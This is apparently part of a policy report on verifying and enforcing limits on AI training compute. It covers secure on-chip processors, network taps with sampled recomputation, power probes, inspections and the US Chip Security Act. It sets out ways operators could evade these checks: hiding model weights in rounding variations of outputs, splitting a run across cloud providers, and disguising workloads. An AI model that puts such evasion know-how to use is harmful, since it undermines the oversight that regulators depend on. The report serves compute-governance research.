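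### Money and readiness

The proposed research budget for flexHEG is $10–100 million. The upper figure is 1% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre. Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy secure processor, an accurate compute graph and automatic checking of the rules. Help from chipmakers may be harder to get than funding, because building the guard into an accelerator involves the maker's most valuable designs.

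At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, the everyday allowance of 1–2% would leave $250–500 per guard for the processor, the encryption hardware and the enclosure. The 5% allowance for regulation would leave $1,250. Both budgets are tight, because the enclosure has to detect drilling while letting out 1,200 watts of heat.

By late 2026, ARIA had paid for the flexHEG reports, and small prototypes could measure power, limit traffic between servers or sign the results of an evaluation. Nobody had publicly shown these prototypes working together to block a training run.

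Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026. "Deployable now" means working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ideas have no clear path to a working system. The table gives the ratings most relevant to training rules.

| Rating | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
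|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections | Cloud companies refusing service, export controls, legal reporting rules |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software | Limits on cluster size using outside network equipment |
| Requires R&D | FLOP metering on the chip, flexHEG's signed records | Off-switches in the chip, licences enforced by hardware |
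| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Limits on cluster size built into the chip |

The bottom two rows contain nearly everything a secure processor would need to enforce a compute ceiling. Some of the ratings look slightly out of date. Ansari marked down confidential computing partly because it didn't support jobs on several GPUs, but Nvidia's newest racks now protect 72 GPUs at once. Ansari also wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, which researchers have since done on small jobs. Neither development gives a regulator a working FLOP meter that the chip's owner can't interfere with.

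Ansari suggests building the system in stages. Regulators could first adapt the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. A secure processor in an enclosure would follow later, for international agreements. Adapting the counters would be the cheapest approach but also the weakest against cheating, because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. They could help a cooperative company report its compute accurately, but would do little to stop a company from hiding a run.

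### Chips that the guard would miss

The estimate of 2.7–3.9 years is for how long older chips will matter for frontier training. They would matter for longer under a fixed compute ceiling, because chips too slow for the largest runs can still contribute to a run of 10^26 FLOP.

In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. About 7,900 H100s, or 0.05% of that stock, can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. If regulators retrofitted or retired 99.9% of the stock, the remaining 15,000 could still complete almost two such runs a year if one operator could collect them. An effective ceiling on training compute would therefore require registering the older chips and tracking them until they wore out. Ansari considers a register achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made chips on processes below 14 nanometres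 in 2023.

Smuggling is a problem mainly for chips without a secure processor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. A smuggled chip with a secure processor would still enforce its ceiling, and if the chip needed a licence, the authority could refuse to renew the licence. According to The Standard, some Chinese companies get around export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A secure processor would help here too, because it would apply the same training rule to every customer, wherever the customer was based.

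Chips from makers outside the scheme are harder to deal with. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced chipmaking, which gives the United States and its allies a way to impose a guard on most of the world's supply. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. Ansari cites a range of assessments of China's progress, from its being "years if not decades" away from supplying itself to its chips already approaching recent Western designs. If the more optimistic assessments are right, Chinese manufacturers could be selling competitive unguarded chips before the first guarded ones are in wide use.

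A compulsory guard could even speed this up. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own chips. A foreign-controlled guard would give buyers a similar reason to look for other suppliers. The alternative is to bring the other manufacturers' governments into the agreement. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits may be especially important because they could quickly add a guard to the accelerators of countries that can't buy Nvidia's latest chips.

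### Recording network traffic and recomputing a sample

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that building a processor that two rival states can both trust should be a low priority for researchers. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for 30 years to make electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Saboteurs can also alter a chip without changing its layout. Researchers have demonstrated this by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon to create a hidden flaw, and such a flaw is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

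Cankaya would instead record the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, then recompute a random sample of the work. No new AI chips are needed. The system works roughly like this:

1. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, copies the traffic to a simple recording device called a network tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A second splitter lets the operator confirm that nothing else gets out.
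3. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a record of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator puts the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers on its own site.
5. At least three separately sourced systems recompute the work and compare it with the recording. The operator trusts one system, the inspectors another and a third party the last. They release a result only if they all agree.

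The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. By the sampling formula used earlier, if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. An operator that can't produce the recorded traffic fails the check outright, but if the recomputed result doesn't match, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be cheating or an ordinary fault.

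Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Nobody has built the full system. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the tap in more detail, expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the labour. In April they had only a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at that speed, so speed doesn't look like a fundamental obstacle.

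A harder problem is that an operator could hide data in a model's answers. Rounding can make a model's output vary slightly between runs, and a cheating operator could encode a message by choosing among the variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape notice. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the operator could smuggle out the example model's one terabyte of weights in under three days. Making the recomputed output match exactly would prevent this.

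Exact recomputation, however, affects how the operator runs ordinary work. Rounding depends on the order in which the chips add numbers, so the operator has to record everything that affects that order, including the chip model, the software versions, how work is divided between chips and the number of requests in each batch. The operator must also avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

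Cankaya argues that the burden is small for inference, because only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single number. Cankaya and colleagues add that DeepSeek has published kernels for a large production model that give identical results every time, supposedly with little loss of speed. That is encouraging for a chatbot service that runs the same software for weeks, but engineers on a research cluster may change the code several times a day and restart jobs after crashes. The servers also exchange file transfers, remote logins and other traffic unrelated to AI, and Cankaya lists as an open question whether operators could make all of this traffic reproducible.

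Training is harder to recompute than inference because each step starts from different weights. If the example run takes a step every ten seconds, it has 250,000 steps. Keeping a seven-terabyte checkpoint for each would require 1.75 exabytes of storage. Hourly checkpoints would require only about five petabytes, but inspectors would have to repeat an average of about half an hour of the cluster's work to check a random step. Thirty checks would use about 2% of the run's compute and have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 10% of the steps. For a similar chance of catching an operator who had falsified 1% of the steps, inspectors would need 300 checks, which would repeat about a fifth of the run.

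The taps would also have to go in different places. A few hundred accelerators serving a chatbot can form a self-contained group that needs taps only on its outside links. A training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster links between chips. Cankaya thinks taps on those fast links would probably have to record only random samples of the traffic. Taps on the outer links can miss a hidden run until its operator tries to take the result out.

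Inspectors could supplement the taps by filling the accelerators' memory with random data and then querying the machines about it. If the machines returned correct responses quickly enough, the memory would have no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory this way and is also investigating network taps.

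Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Three thousand such proofs would take about 28 days on one A100, or one day on 28 A100s. That is feasible for inference on a model of this size, but training would also require proofs of the backward pass and weight update.

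### Inspectors, power probes and cloud companies

The table compares the main ways to check compliance without changing the accelerator, with the secure processor in the last row.

| Method | What it can show | Can it stop a run? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic and recomputation | Whether recorded work matches the declaration | No | Work whose results never leave the cluster |
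| Power probes | Signs of undeclared training | No | The model's total FLOP |
| Inspectors | Missing chips, hidden links, signs of tampering | Only if they can order a shutdown | Activity between visits |
| Cloud companies' records | Large jobs run by customers | Yes, by cutting off the customer | Companies' own data centres |
| Secure processor | FLOP and evaluation results for each model | Yes | Chips that don't have one |

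Cloud companies can already stop a customer's training run by suspending the account or withdrawing the chips, which Ansari describes as common practice. But a customer could split the work among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which someone hides the training of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Cloud companies could catch this only by sharing records. A company that trains in its own data centre would have to stop its own run.

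Physical inspections face no major technical obstacles, but they take a lot of labour. The most rigorous version would combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests on sample chips. Ansari cites a judgement by Brundage and colleagues that this isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Inspectors also need to know where to go. Heat-sensing satellites could help them find undeclared data centres, which secure processors on other people's chips could not do.

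Power probes have performed well in small laboratory tests, and operators could fit them to existing machines. They would be most useful for helping inspectors decide where to look.

For a domestic regulator, detection may be nearly as good as prevention. If a probe or a tap flagged the example run within a day, the regulator would have four weeks to get a court order or have the power cut off before the run reached 10^26 FLOP. Detection wouldn't be enough for light fine-tuning, which could be over in less than an hour, or against a state that had openly abandoned a treaty, because nobody could enforce the court order. A secure processor has its clearest advantage in these two cases, but light fine-tuning is the hardest kind of training to recognise, and a state has the best chance of breaking into the enclosure.

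### Location tracking and the law in December 2026

The United States is close to requiring security mechanisms that monitor where exported AI chips are, but not what they compute. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

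The final text wasn't yet public, though people familiar with the negotiations told the newspaper that it had changed little. The June version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose which mechanisms to require, such as periodic audits, statements from a reliable company or signals that verify a chip's location. It doesn't direct the department to require anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't affect an American company training a model at home.

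The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) was slightly closer to a training rule than the June version. It would have made the Commerce Department study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June version's list of methods to study includes neither, although the department may still examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

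The timetable also became longer. The 2025 bill required location checks within 180 days of becoming law, while the June version allows a year for the first requirements. The department would have two years from the law's passage to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable enough for a smuggler to move chips before the auditors arrive.

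The June version would let the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if foreign chips not covered by the rules were available in large enough numbers to put American companies at an undue disadvantage. A law requiring secure processors would probably face pressure for a similar exception, and using it would lift the requirement just as chips without secure processors became a serious alternative.

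Location checks are cheap compared with a secure processor. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need several dozen of these servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the bill to require the equivalent of 10 extra full-time government staff, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031.

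In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster it could do the tracking. Foster said the company never put this in writing. This is a reason to be cautious about the industry's claims of infeasibility, although reporting a chip's location is far easier than blocking a training run.

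*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new requirement to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software applies to neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also physically inspect some installations after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

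A separate Commerce Department rule from November comes closer to regulating training. The Business Times describes it as a first step towards blocking Chinese companies' access to clusters that could train advanced models. The rule restricts who can use the chips but doesn't measure what anyone trains on them.

Reliable location records would still be useful for a later training rule, because they could form the basis of the chip register that a compute ceiling would need and help inspectors find older chips without a guard. The June version allows but doesn't require the Commerce Department to keep such a record, which would cover only exported chips. Foster's planned bill on chip licences would go further, although a licence alone wouldn't limit how much training a chip does.
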